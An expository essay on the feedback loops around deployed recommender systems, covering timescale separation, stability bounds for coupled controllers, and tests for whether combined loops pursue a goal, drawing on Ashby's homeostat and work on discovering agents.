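# Nested feedback loops in deployed learning systems: when each can be analysed alone, and when together they pursue a goal

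## The loops around a deployed learning system

A recommender system is software that picks, from a large stock of videos, songs, products or posts, the few that a person will see next. Most large ones rely on a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights fitted to past data during training. Once a company deploys such a model by releasing it to real users, new data depend on the model, because people mostly click on what it shows them. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) describe this as a feedback loop in which users' choices shape the data that train the recommender, and the trained recommender influences their later choices.

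That description combines processes that run at very different speeds. In *Looking Back to the Future*, MacKenzie (2026) gives examples of feedback loops in adaptive systems that last from under a second to months or even years, and urges researchers to describe and quantify them more fully. A recommender is part of three distinct loops. The inference loop completes a cycle within seconds or minutes, the retraining loop within hours or weeks, and the organisational loop over weeks, months or years. The users also change at their own pace.

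### The inference loop

When a YouTube viewer finishes a video about mending a bicycle, the suggestions beside it could come from billions of videos. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a YouTube model that narrows the choice. Its input includes the person's watch history, roughly the hundred most recent videos in one set of experiments, and it produces a set of candidates that other models then put in order. This has to happen while the viewer waits. On Instagram Reels, an early ranking stage scores about a thousand videos per request, with a time limit in the tens of milliseconds (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Memory Layer*). *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives 36 milliseconds for the model behind the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou.

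The system records whether the viewer clicks, watches or scrolls past, and includes that reaction in the model's input on a later request. This changes only the input, not the model's weights. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes this step for the Netflix homepage, which its system builds a few rows at a time. Before each new batch, the system updates the model's input with the rows it has already shown and the viewer's latest reactions to them. In a live test, these reactions quickly influenced the next recommendations, and the influence faded after a day or two.

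Each cycle takes about as long as the person takes to react, because the computer's part is very short. That may be seconds on a short-video feed, but much longer when the useful reaction is whether someone finished a film.

### The retraining loop

The same click is also training data. The company logs it together with what was on the screen, and a training program uses the log to adjust the weights to better predict or increase a quantity called the training signal. YouTube's candidate model learns to predict the videos that people clicked, and a handcrafted reward determines how likely each click is to enter the training set. Netflix gives a series that someone watches through in one night a higher score than a film watched for ten minutes, and gives an abandoned title a negative score. People wrote these rules, but the updates run automatically. An update affects every user because they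 share the same weights, whereas a click in the inference loop changes one person's next page.

The model that Netflix tested on its users is nearly a pure example of a myopic learner, one trained only on the immediate results of its actions. It estimates the immediate value of each row or title, given the user and the page so far. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different design for YouTube's watch page, where the ranking model estimates the long-term value of an ordering from a reward built on the interactions in a session. But Netflix also uses experiments to tune its scoring rules to track long-term satisfaction. The people who set a myopic learner's training signal can therefore still direct it toward long-term results.

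Feedback around this loop is reinforcing when it strengthens the original change and correcting when it weakens it. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds on YouTube Music. The reinforcing kind arises because listeners often play songs they already know. The ranking model places those songs high, where they collect more plays, and the model learns from those plays in the next round of training. The correcting kind appeared when the team raised the scores of new releases by a fixed factor at the moment of display, without changing the model. New releases appeared far more often for the first few days, and then the gain disappeared. The boost had increased their displays more than their plays, so training on that record pushed them down again. Retraining was not the only cause, since separate rules on the homepage demote overexposed items faster than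 the model can adapt.

How long a cycle takes depends partly on how long the company waits for a reaction. *CS3* (2026) describes a recommender trained on streaming data, which means that reactions reach the training program as they come in rather than in large stored batches. Even there, the system waits before it counts a displayed item as an example. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a ByteDance system that keeps a record on disk of what a shopper saw until the shopper decides on a purchase, which can take days. Cycles can be much shorter where reactions come fast, as at Yandex Music. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment there in which a single model replaced more than fifteen candidate generators and two ranking stages for the users involved.

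| System | What the company renews | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram Reels (Na and colleagues) | Stored representations of videos | Every 15 seconds, reaching users' requests in about 20 |
| ByteDance (Liu and colleagues) | Representations of users and items | About every minute |
| ByteDance (Liu and colleagues) | The rest of the network's weights | Daily |
| Yandex Music (Lipkina and colleagues) | The model that answers users | Every ten minutes, from events typically under an hour old |
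| Streaming recommender (*CS3*) | Model parameters | Typically within an hour, often about 30 minutes |
| Netflix homepage (Wang and colleagues) | The whole model | Daily, with larger passes from time to time |
| YouTube candidates (He and colleagues) | The candidate model | Continuous training, on about 250 million examples a day |
| YouTube Music (Ranganathan and colleagues) | The ranking model | Continuous training on the past four weeks, with regular releases |

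### How often a loop updates, and how far it moves

The intervals in the last column show how often each system updates, but a system's effective speed also depends on how far each update moves it. A system that updates often can still change slowly if each update is small, so the intervals alone are not enough to rank these systems by speed.

A little arithmetic makes the point. Suppose that each update closes a fraction *a* of the gap between the present model and the model that today's data would eventually produce. After *n* updates, (1 − *a*)ⁿ of the gap remains. If *a* is 0.001 and the updates come every ten minutes, closing half the gap takes about 693 updates, or nearly five days. A model that changes once a day with *a* equal to 0.5 gets there in one. (The fractions are invented, and companies rarely publish real ones.)

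YouTube Music's ranking model probably changes often but gradually. It trains continuously on a four-week window of data. If every day supplies the same number of examples, one day makes up less than 4 percent of the window, and a week after listeners change their habits, three quarters of the window still reflects the old ones.

At ByteDance a single training run contains a fast part and a slow part. The fast part consists of embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for individual users and items, and only a small share of these change in any short period. Liu and colleagues write that the remaining weights "move much slower", so they send these to the serving machines once a day, and they saw no conspicuous loss from doing so. They also simulated different update intervals on a public set of advertising clicks, measuring AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked advert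 above an unclicked one. AUC rose from 79.66 percent with updates every five hours to 79.78 with hourly updates and 79.80 with updates every half hour. Updating ten times as often therefore produced a small gain, most of it from the change to hourly updates. Because the simulation replayed fixed data, it measures how well a model keeps up with users but not how quickly the model changes them.

Instagram's 15-second refresh quickly puts a new clip's representation into use, which matters a lot for that clip. But the kinds of video the system favours may still take far longer to change.

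### The organisational loop

Another loop runs through people in the company, who choose what to measure, read the results of experiments, launch or withdraw versions, and set targets. This loop turns less often, but one turn can change the system a lot, because a launch may replace the training signal or the entire model.

In the YouTube example, an engineer might suspect that a different reward would leave viewers more satisfied with what they watch next. Training a model on the new reward takes hours, but checking the engineer's guess requires an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the product and compares the results. Wang and colleagues at YouTube say that real satisfaction takes days or weeks to become visible.

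Companies usually most want to know about effects that appear after a test has ended. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice, drawing on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Its standard problem is to predict how a change in ranking will affect the number of daily users six months ahead, given seven days of clicks, likes and return visits. These short-run measures are proxy metrics, stand-ins for a result that nobody can yet observe. Typical tests last between three days and three months, while companies usually track long-term business results by the quarter or the year. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. The organisational loop therefore has many short cycles of testing within a few long cycles of tracking business results.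 Test results are only one input to a launch decision, which also depends on judgments about costs and benefits that the metrics miss.

These movements are often small. Netflix's new homepage model raised the company's main launch metric by 0.24 percent in a 14-day test, which the team counts among its largest gains from an algorithm in recent years. In the same test, the model also changed the mix of titles on people's screens, including the balance between new and established titles and between series and films. Nobody had optimised for those changes, and the team plans to investigate them.

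Software has begun to do part of this work too. At YouTube, Wang and colleagues gave much of the experimental cycle to agents built on large language models. One agent runs every five minutes to propose and train variants, and another chooses once a day which variants to test live. The agents complete about a hundred experiments a week, up from between one and ten with human teams. Engineers still supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics. The gain comes from producing ideas with less effort and running more tests. Users react no sooner, so satisfaction data takes as long to arrive as before.

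### User adaptation

Users and creators adapt to a service without the company scheduling it. Users learn what the service is good for and form habits around it, or lose patience and leave. Creators notice which videos get shown and make more like them.

The evidence suggests that users respond to changes over weeks and months. Participants in the workshop reported that on social media a ranking change can take around a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily use. Sigerson and colleagues also cite an experiment at the internet radio service Pandora, where changing the amount of advertising could have more than twice as large an effect after a year as after two months. When Bing deliberately worsened its search results, people at first put more effort into refining their queries and only gradually came back less often, so a two-week test could have measured the extra effort but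 missed much of the decline in use.

This delay seems to lead to few wrong launch decisions. The participants thought it rare for an effect to change sign between the short and the long run, and an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix found that the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95 percent of cases. The analysis is weaker evidence that users have finished adapting by two months, because some effects take a month to get halfway. Companies also tend to stop clearly harmful experiments early, so the long-running ones are unrepresentative.

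A lasting change in users' behaviour can come partly from the recommender. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that users watched more for weeks after a one-week campaign. They attribute this largely to the recommender, which had learned from users' responses to the campaign.

### Two questions about the loops

Anyone who wants to understand such a system would like to study one loop at a time. Whether that is legitimate is the question of timescale separation: may a loop be analysed with the slower ones held fixed and the faster ones already settled? Roughly, it may if the fast process nearly settles before the slow one has changed much. For an evening's viewing on a service that retrains once a day, treating the weights as fixed looks safe. Retraining and user adaptation are harder to pull apart. A four-week training window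 and a month-long half-way point for user reactions are about the same length, so neither process obviously counts as settled while the other moves. (The two figures come from different services, and the comparison is only suggestive.)

The other question is whether the loops together pursue a goal. Here, that means the coupled system reaches the same outcome from many starting points and finds a new route when the old one is blocked or stops yielding a benefit. An unplanned side effect, such as Netflix's altered mix of titles, does not necessarily meet this definition.

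Whether the loops can be analysed separately depends on their relative speeds, and whether they pursue a goal together depends on how the whole system responds to a disturbance, so answering one question does not settle the other. Imagine a company whose myopic model finishes adapting to each new training signal well before the next launch decision, and whose managers always keep the version with the most hours watched. An analyst could study the model and the managers separately and describe both correctly. Together they would still push towards more hours watched, and if the company banned autoplay, later rounds of selection could favour some other feature that kept people watching. Now imagine a service where users' tastes and the model's weights change at the same pace, each in response to the other. No one could analyse either alone, yet the pair might drift or cycle, without returning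 to any particular outcome after a disturbance. Faster experimentation of the kind YouTube's agents allow could therefore prevent the first company's loops from being analysed separately without changing what its launches select for.

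## When a fast loop can be treated as settled

The case for studying one part of a system at a time comes from economics. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) studied "nearly decomposable" systems, whose variables fall into groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. In the short run, each group behaves almost as if it were alone. In the long run, the variables inside each group have settled into a fixed relation to one another, so the groups influence each other only through aggregates such as a total or an average.

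Heat in an office building behaves this way. Suppose the outside walls let no heat through and the building has two rooms of two cubicles each. Within a room, a cubicle warms by 1 degree per hour for each degree by which its neighbour is warmer. Across the wall between the rooms, the rate is 0.01 degrees per hour for each degree of difference. A temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room then halves every 21 minutes, while the difference between the two rooms' averages halves every 35 hours. For the first hour or so, anyone studying one room can ignore the other. After that, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

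In *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, Shpak, Stadler and colleagues write the table of links in such a system as A = A* + εC, where A* holds the links inside groups, εC holds all other links, and ε is small. The groups would never interact if ε were zero. With a small ε, each group keeps nearly the same internal dynamics, and its aggregate drifts slowly. The aggregate description is accurate only for a limited time, which depends on the gap between the speeds of the internal dynamics and the drift. Shpak and colleagues found that evolving populations meet the small-ε condition in a wide range of cases under point mutation, which changes one site of a genome at a time, as long as mutation is rare. The condition is hard to satisfy under recombination, which shuffles stretches of genome between parents.

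Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, derived the error of the approximation and found that it depends on both the size of ε and how strongly each group is connected internally. A group that almost splits in two, for example, takes a long time to settle, and even weak outside links can disturb it in the meantime.

Near-decomposability could describe two communities of users who rarely watch the same videos and affect each other only through the recommender's shared weights. It is a poor description of a recommender and its users, because they are strongly coupled. These two may be separable only because they change at different speeds. One side may change little in a day even if it eventually responds strongly to the other. Singular perturbation theory is the mathematics for this situation.

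### The reduced model

Let *x* stand for the state of the fast process and *u* for the state of the slow one. Each affects the other:

*x*′ = *f*(*x*, *u*)

*u*′ = ε *g*(*x*, *u*)

The prime means rate of change, and the small number ε makes *u* change slowly. For a recommender, *x* might be the model's weights and *u* the training signal that managers choose.

To simplify the pair, an analyst first freezes *u* and watches *x*. Suppose that *x* goes to the same resting state wherever it starts. That state depends on the frozen value of *u*, so the analyst repeats the exercise for other values and obtains a function *h*(*u*), the settled state for each setting of the slow variable. The last step is to put *h*(*u*) in place of *x* in the slow equation:

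*u*′ = ε *g*(*h*(*u*), *u*)

This is the reduced model, which has fewer variables. As ε shrinks towards zero, its solutions approach those of the full pair, except during a short initial period while *x* is still settling. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2021) goes through these steps for controllers that steer physical systems such as electricity grids. Engineers can often measure how a grid settles, but nobody knows *h* nearly as well for the users of a video service, so the method applies to them only as far as its assumptions hold for them.

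An analyst may study the fast loop with the slow one frozen, but not the reverse, because the slow equation still contains the fast loop's settled response.

Suppose an internet radio station plays *u* adverts an hour, and its audience settles at 10 − 2*u* hours of listening a week. (The numbers are invented, but Pandora's listeners did respond to advertising with a long delay.) At three adverts an hour, people listen for four hours and hear twelve adverts a week. If the station moves to three and a half, they hear fourteen in the first week, but once their habits have adjusted they listen for three hours and hear ten and a half. A manager who treats listening as fixed, or relies on a one-week test, will therefore raise the number of adverts. A manager who uses the settled response will cut it to two and a half an hour, which gives the highest settled weekly total, 12.5.

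The controllers that Hauswirth and colleagues describe avoid this mistake by including the slope of *h*, which measures how much the settled state changes when *u* changes. They do not need *h* itself, because they can measure the current state directly. Similarly, the radio station would need to know how many hours of listening it eventually loses for each extra advert, but it would not need a full theory of its listeners.

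### How slow is slow enough

A result about ever smaller ε gives no figure for a real system, where ε has some definite size. Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization*, derived one. In their basic setting, a controller moves *u* downhill on a cost function while a physical system *x* responds. They proved that the pair converges to points where the cost is level, which include its minima, whenever

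ε < γ / (ζ*L*)

The constants refer to *W*, a measure of how far *x* is from its settled state. Like stored energy, *W* is zero when *x* has settled and positive otherwise.

- γ measures how quickly *x* settles. With *u* held still, *W* falls at a rate of at least γ times the squared distance between *x* and *h*(*u*).
- ζ measures how much a change in *u* unsettles *x*. The slope of *W* with respect to *u* is at most ζ times that distance.
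- *L* measures how much the controller reacts to a state that has not settled. Its chosen direction changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance.

The controller can therefore be faster when the system settles quickly. It has to be slower if each of its moves shifts the settled state a lot, or if it reacts strongly to the values the system passes through before it settles.

The proof tracks a weighted sum of the cost and *W*. The controller's descent and the natural settling of *x* always reduce this sum, while the terms from each process disturbing the other can increase it. Below the bound, the reductions outweigh any increases everywhere, so the sum keeps falling until both processes are at rest.

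The bound can also be read as a condition on loop gain. The ratio ζ/γ limits how strongly the system responds to the controller, and ε*L* limits how strongly the controller responds to the system. Their product must be less than one, so that a disturbance shrinks each time it goes round the loop. A practical consequence, described in the 2021 review, concerns the penalties engineers often add to the cost to keep a system within limits. A steeper penalty raises *L* and lowers the permitted ε in proportion. By the same reasoning, a company that applies a sharp penalty when a metric crosses a line would have to make smaller corrections.

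Keeping ε below the bound is sufficient for stability but not necessary, and the bound can be much stricter than it needs to be. Hauswirth and colleagues tested it on two randomly generated systems, each with twenty state variables and five inputs. One coupled system became unstable only when ε was more than about 10 times the bound. The other became unstable only above 290 times the bound, although at 200 times it already converged much more slowly than the reduced model. Exceeding the bound is therefore weak evidence that a system is unstable. The examples also suggest that performance gets worse gradually before stability is lost, which would give an operator some warning.

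For some controllers no such bound exists. Hauswirth and colleagues consider one designed to bring *x* to zero by minimising its absolute value. The slope of the absolute value is +1 above zero and −1 below it, however close *x* is to zero, so the controller pushes at full strength until *x* crosses zero and then reverses. No finite *L* can describe this jump in slope. In their simulation of a larger system with an objective of this kind, the reduced model reached the optimum but the coupled system did not settle there.

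They make the same claim for a system with one variable, *x*′ = −*ax* + *bu*, where it looks too strong. Combining the two equations gives *x*″ = −*ax*′ − *k* sign(*x*), with *k* a positive constant. This is a damped oscillator, so its swings die away. Fixed steps are a clearer source of trouble. A company that moves a ranking weight up or down by one notch each quarter, depending on which side of its target a metric lies, will keep stepping back and forth around the target however long it waits between steps.

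### Habits that form in two stages

A small example shows how far the reduced model can go wrong. Suppose that a video service wants its users to watch a certain amount of long video, *r*. The operator sets *u*, the strength with which the homepage promotes long videos. People first try what they see, and what they try later becomes a habit. Let *x*₁ be the amount they try and *x*₂ the amount they watch by habit, with time in weeks:

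*x*₁′ = *u* − *x*₁

*x*₂′ = *x*₁ − *x*₂

*u*′ = −*e*(*x*₂ − *r*)

Each stage takes about a week to catch up with the one before it. The operator watches the habit and corrects the promotion at speed *e*, which corresponds to ε.

With *u* frozen, both stages settle at *u*, so *h*(*u*) = *u* for each. Substituting gives the reduced model *u*′ = −*e*(*u* − *r*). Its solution approaches the target smoothly, and a larger *e* always makes the approach quicker. The reduced model therefore leaves out the possibility that an operator could correct too fast.

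The full system's behaviour depends on the roots of *s*³ + 2*s*² + *s* + *e* = 0. Up to *e* = 4/27, or about 0.15, all three roots are real and negative, and the system approaches the target smoothly. Between 4/27 and 2, two of the roots are complex numbers with negative real parts, and habits swing around the target before they settle. Above 2, the swings grow without limit, at least in the equations.

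| Correction speed *e* (per week) | Reduced model: gap halves every | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.9 weeks | Smooth; after an initial lag, the gap halves about every 12 weeks |
| 0.5 | 1.4 weeks | 12-week swings that halve every 3.2 weeks |
| 1 | 0.7 weeks | 8.4-week swings that halve every 5.7 weeks |
| 2 | 0.35 weeks | 6.3-week swings that never shrink |
| 3 | 0.23 weeks | 5.4-week swings that double every 7.9 weeks |

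At 0.05 the reduced model is close enough for most purposes, but at 1 it gets even the direction of change wrong. It predicts that doubling the correction speed from 0.5 to 1 makes the system settle faster, when the system actually settles more slowly.

The cause is delay. An operator who sees too little long viewing pushes harder, and keeps pushing while earlier pushes are still taking effect. For the 6.3-week swing at *e* = 2, each stage of habit delays the swing by an eighth of a cycle and reduces it to 71 percent of its size, so the two stages together delay it by a quarter of a cycle and halve it. The operator's corrections accumulate over time, which adds another quarter-cycle of delay. A correction meant to oppose the swing therefore takes effect half a cycle late and reinforces it. After one trip round the loop, the swing is *e*/2 times its original size, so the boundary is at *e*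 = 2.

If *W* is half the squared distance from the settled state, then γ is 1/2, ζ is the square root of 2, and *L* is 1. The bound of Hauswirth and colleagues is then about 0.35 here, and the true limit is nearly six times as large. A better choice of *W* might narrow the gap. But 0.35 is more than twice 4/27, so an operator who stays within the bound can still see swings that the reduced model rules out, because the bound guarantees only that the system comes to rest, not what path it takes.

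Stability also depends on the number of stages in which habits form. If they formed in a single one-week stage, the same calculation would give a bound of 1, and in fact no correction speed would make the system unstable. An analyst who had measured only users' average response time, and not how the response develops over time, could not tell which case applied.

### Stability without separation

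Slow correction has a price, because an operator who waits for everything to settle also reacts late to outside events. Bianchi and Dörfler (2024), in *A Stability Condition for Online Feedback Optimization without Timescale Separation*, looked for conditions under which the controller can run at any speed. They measure how far the physical system and the controller each are from their final states, and call these distances *V*ₓ and *V*ᵤ. With α as the controller's speed, their assumptions are

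*V*ₓ′ ≤ −μ₁*V*ₓ + θ₁*V*ᵤ

*V*ᵤ′ ≤ α(−μ₂*V*ᵤ + θ₂*V*ₓ)

The two μ's measure how strongly each side corrects itself, and the two θ's measure how strongly the other side can disturb it. If μ₁μ₂ is greater than θ₁θ₂, the pair is stable for every positive α. This is because, when the two distances are suitably weighted, whichever is larger at the moment shrinks, since its self-correction outweighs anything the smaller one can add. The speed α multiplies both terms in the controller's line, so it doesn't change which term is larger.

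In one of Bianchi and Dörfler's examples, the cost is 0.01*u*² + *y*², where *y* is the system's measured output. The new condition barely holds, because it requires a curvature in *u* above 0.0198 and the cost's curvature is 0.02. The earlier bound of Hauswirth and colleagues would have guaranteed stability only for controller speeds α below 10.1. When Bianchi and Dörfler made an outside disturbance jump back and forth, a slow controller tracked the moving optimum poorly, while one with α = 100 reached it quickly after each jump. At still higher speeds, the system remained stable but overshot and oscillated.

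Where the condition fails, a designer can enforce it by penalising the controller's own action, but the controller then settles somewhere other than the true optimum. In the two-stage example, the operator has no self-correction, since *u* changes only in response to *x*₂. Suppose that promotion is penalised, so that *u*′ = −*e*(*x*₂ − *r* + *cu*). Once *c* is greater than 1/8, habits settle for every value of *e*, but at *r*/(1 + *c*), which is at least 11 percent short of the target. The simplest form of the dominance argument requires the stricter condition that *c* be above 1, in which case habits settle at less than half of the target.

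These results weaken any simple rule that coupled loops need different speeds, although an analyst still needs that separation to use the reduced model. Bianchi and Dörfler's condition guarantees that a system ends up at a single optimum, but without separation the reduced model may still be badly wrong about the path the system takes there and how long it takes. The condition also applies to fewer problems than the 2019 bound, which covers cost functions with several local minima. Bianchi and Dörfler's method seems hard to extend to those.

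### Learners with noisy data

So far the equations have been smooth and free of chance. A retraining loop works in steps, each based on a sample of what users happened to do. Hauswirth and colleagues left open in 2019 whether analogues of their stability results hold for noisy systems that move in steps. A separate body of theory, two-timescale stochastic approximation, covers many such cases. It describes a fast learner and a slow one that update together:

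*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ + *a*ₙ(*f*(*x*ₙ, *u*ₙ) + noise)

*u*ₙ₊₁ = *u*ₙ + *b*ₙ(*g*(*x*ₙ, *u*ₙ) + noise)

The step sizes *a*ₙ and *b*ₙ must each shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the learner can move any distance, and quickly enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that the noise averages out. The ratio *b*ₙ/*a*ₙ must also go to zero. Steps of 1/*n*^0.6 for the fast learner and 1/*n* for the slow one meet these requirements. The slow learner's steps are about a sixth as large as the fast learner's after 100 updates, and a hundredth as large after 100,000.

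The rest of the argument follows the reduced model. For each frozen *u*, the noise-free fast equation must have one stable resting state *h*(*u*) that changes smoothly enough with *u*. The reduced slow equation must also have one stable resting state. If the noise is well behaved and the learners' values stay bounded, then with probability one the slow learner converges to its resting state and the fast learner converges to the matching value of *h*. The learners can update equally often, because only their step sizes make one faster than the other.

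Deployed recommenders usually do not meet these conditions, because their step sizes must stay above zero to track changing users. With a constant step, the fast learner never quite settles. If it closes a fraction *a* of its remaining gap at each update, its random variation has a standard deviation √(*a*/(2 − *a*)) times that of a single noisy observation, which is 23 percent for *a* = 0.1 and 7 percent for *a* = 0.01. Larger steps make the fast loop settle sooner but also increase its noise.

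The noise can also bias the slow loop. If the slow loop responds in proportion to *x*, positive and negative errors cancel and only the average matters. They do not cancel if it responds to the square of *x*. For example, when *x* averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.23, its square averages about 1.05. In such cases the analyst has to average the slow equation over the whole spread of settled values instead of substituting a single one. Launch decisions could easily have this problem, since managers tend to respond sharply when a metric crosses a threshold and hardly at all to other changes.

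### Where the approximation fails

An analyst can treat a fast loop as settled only if it reaches a known resting state, or at least a stable spread of values, when the slow loop is held fixed. Some loops never settle. For example, creators might copy whatever format the model favoured last month, and the model might mark a format down once too many creators use it, so that formats rise and fall in turn under a fixed training signal. If the cycle is regular and the system returns to it after a disturbance, the analyst can use the average over a cycle in place of a settled state. Repeated retraining may also fail to settle, because it converges only under certain conditions on how strongly people respond to the model.

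Other loops have several resting states. Suppose the activity *x* of some community on a platform follows *x*′ = *u* + *x* − *x*³, where *u* is how strongly the recommender promotes it and zero stands for an ordinary level of each. The +*x* term represents activity attracting more activity. For *u* between about −0.385 and 0.385, the community can be stable at either a low or a high level, and *u* alone does not determine which. The reduced model must then include the system's history.

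Slow drift makes this worse. If the platform gradually increases promotion from a low value, activity rises slowly until *u* passes 0.385, then jumps from about −0.58 to 1.15. Bringing *u* back to 0.38 does not undo the jump, because the platform would have to lower *u* below −0.385. Close to the threshold, the community also recovers from disturbances more and more slowly, so the process the analyst assumed was fast no longer is. However small ε is, the separation of timescales fails in some region around the threshold.

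The slow loop can have several possible end points even when the fast loop settles to a single state for each setting. The 2021 review by Hauswirth and colleagues includes a simulation in which the function to be minimised, (*y*² − 1)², has two equally good minima, at −1 and 1, and the physical system overshoots before it settles. From the chosen starting point, the reduced model, which treats the physical system as already settled, goes to 1. The full system went to 1, went to −1 or diverged, depending on the controller's speed. Checking only that the full system had come to rest would not show whether it had reached the minimum that the reduced model predicted.

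Long memory is harder to notice. The 2019 bound assumes that the fast system's gap shrinks at least exponentially, so it keeps halving within some fixed time. If the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/*t*, each halving takes twice as long as the one before, and no positive γ satisfies the assumption. Even a memory of fixed length can matter. In the habit example, the two one-week stages give an average delay of two weeks and a stability limit of 2. If users instead did nothing for two weeks and then responded all at once, the limit would be about 0.79. YouTube Music's ranking model trains on a four-week window, so its clicks could look steady while much of its training data still came from before the last change.

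Separation can also disappear after an analyst has checked it. Hauswirth and colleagues give the example of accelerated gradient descent, an optimisation method whose damping fades as it runs. The reduced model converges, but the coupled system eventually becomes unstable because the fading damping in effect makes the controller more and more aggressive. A company could lose separation in a similar way by speeding up its organisational loop. YouTube's experimenting agents do not necessarily speed up that loop, since a test that never leads to a launch leaves the product unchanged. In the habit example, an operator who corrects by a tenth of the gap once a week has an *e* of 0.1, and habits approach the target smoothly, with the gap halving about every five weeks. If the operator made the same correction every day, *e* would be 0.7, and habits would swing around the target in ten-week cycles,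 with the swings halving about every four weeks.

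## How to test whether coupled loops pursue a goal

A reduced model shows where coupled loops settle, but settling is weak evidence that they pursue a goal. A cup of tea settles at room temperature too, and if someone opens a window in winter, the tea cools with the room and nothing restores its earlier temperature.

When a window opens in a room with a thermostat, the heater runs for longer and keeps the room near 20 degrees. The thermostat can correct this disturbance only if the heater adds heat. If an electrician reversed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, making the room colder. A household that noticed the problem and rewired the heater would have found a new way to keep the room near 20 degrees.

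Each kind of behaviour needs a different test. To see whether a system settles, an observer can leave it alone. To see whether it corrects for a disturbance, the observer has to disturb the outcome, for example by opening the window. To see whether it changes its means, which system-level goal-seeking requires, the observer has to alter the link between the system's actions and the outcome, as the electrician did.

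### Ashby's double feedback

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that passes this last test. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked how a nervous system that works mechanically can produce behaviour that suits its surroundings. He called behaviour adaptive if it keeps an animal's essential variables, such as the level of glucose in its blood, within the limits the animal needs to survive. For example, a kitten that meets a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, but an experienced cat sits where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, and moves when the fire grows or dies down.

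Ashby explains the change with two feedback loops. The first runs between the animal and its surroundings, as when the cat feels the heat, moves, and feels the heat again. The second acts on the first only when an essential variable leaves its limits. It then keeps changing how the animal reacts until the variable stays within them. Ashby called such a system ultrastable. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* quotes his 1960 definition, in which the second feedback works "intermittently and at a much slower order of speed".

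His machine, the homeostat, has four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position affects the currents that move the other magnets. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and a stepping switch moves to a new setting, which changes how the magnets influence one another. Ashby took the values for these settings from a table of random numbers. Each of the four switches has 25 positions, giving 390,625 combinations.

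In one experiment he connected a single unit to itself and then reversed the connection, so that the current pushed the magnet away from the centre. The magnet swung out, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back. After a second reversal, three settings failed before a fourth worked. In a test with two units, he reversed the first unit's effect on the second. The switch eventually reached a setting that reversed the second unit's effect on the first, which compensated for his change.

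Ashby compares the homeostat with an ordinary autopilot, which keeps a plane level in turbulent air. If someone connected the autopilot backwards to the ailerons, the flaps that roll the plane, it would keep making every roll worse. A homeostat connected the same way would also make the roll worse, but only until the growing roll set off its switches. An observer who had seen the two devices only when they were correctly connected, in turbulent air, could not have told them apart.

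Part of Ashby's argument rests on what he calls a truism, that unstable arrangements tend to destroy themselves, so stable ones remain. Any system that changes at random until something stops it will eventually come to rest. The reversals are better evidence of a goal, because the homeostat returned to the same limits after each change to its wiring.

The search is blind, so it can be very slow. Ashby notes that a thermostat assembled at random has an even chance of being stable. If ten such parts all had to be right at once, and each attempt reset all ten, a random search would take 1,024 attempts on average. If the search could keep each part once it was right, it would take about 20. A company that tests one feature at a time and keeps what works is closer to the second kind of search.

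Companies can have the same double feedback. The model and its users form the fast loop. In the slow loop, people replace the training signal when some metric leaves its acceptable range. Di Paolo (2006) points out in *Ultrastability* that essential variables can act on a system's parameters in different ways, and that Ashby's step-like switches are only one of them. A management meeting could be another. In Ashby's homeostat, a good setting needs time to bring a magnet back inside its limit, and a switch that moved again too soon would abandon that setting. Similarly, a company that judges a new version before users have adapted risks abandoning a good training signal.

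The analogy is limited because the homeostat stops at the first arrangement that keeps its magnets within bounds, while a company that always keeps the version with the most hours watched never has a reason to stop.

### Would it act differently in a different world?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it acts, if its actions influenced the world differently. This general definition resembles Ashby's reversal test. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

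The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the cheese were on the right with probability 0.1 instead, these two probabilities would swap, and a mouse that had learned of the change would go left.

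Kenton and colleagues represent this in a causal graph with two kinds of variable. Object-level variables describe a single run: the mouse's choice *D*, its position *X*, and whether it gets the cheese, *U*. Arrows run from *D* to *X* and from *X* to *U*. Each also has a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, which sets how it depends on the variables before it. *D̃* is the mouse's decision rule, *X̃* is the chance of slipping, and *Ũ* is the chance that the cheese is on the right. Changing *X̃* or *Ũ* can change the decision rule, so arrows run from both to *D̃*. To find such arrows in an unknown system, an experimenter changes one mechanism and checks whether a second responds while all other variables are held fixed. The change has to last for many runs so that the mouse can learn about it.

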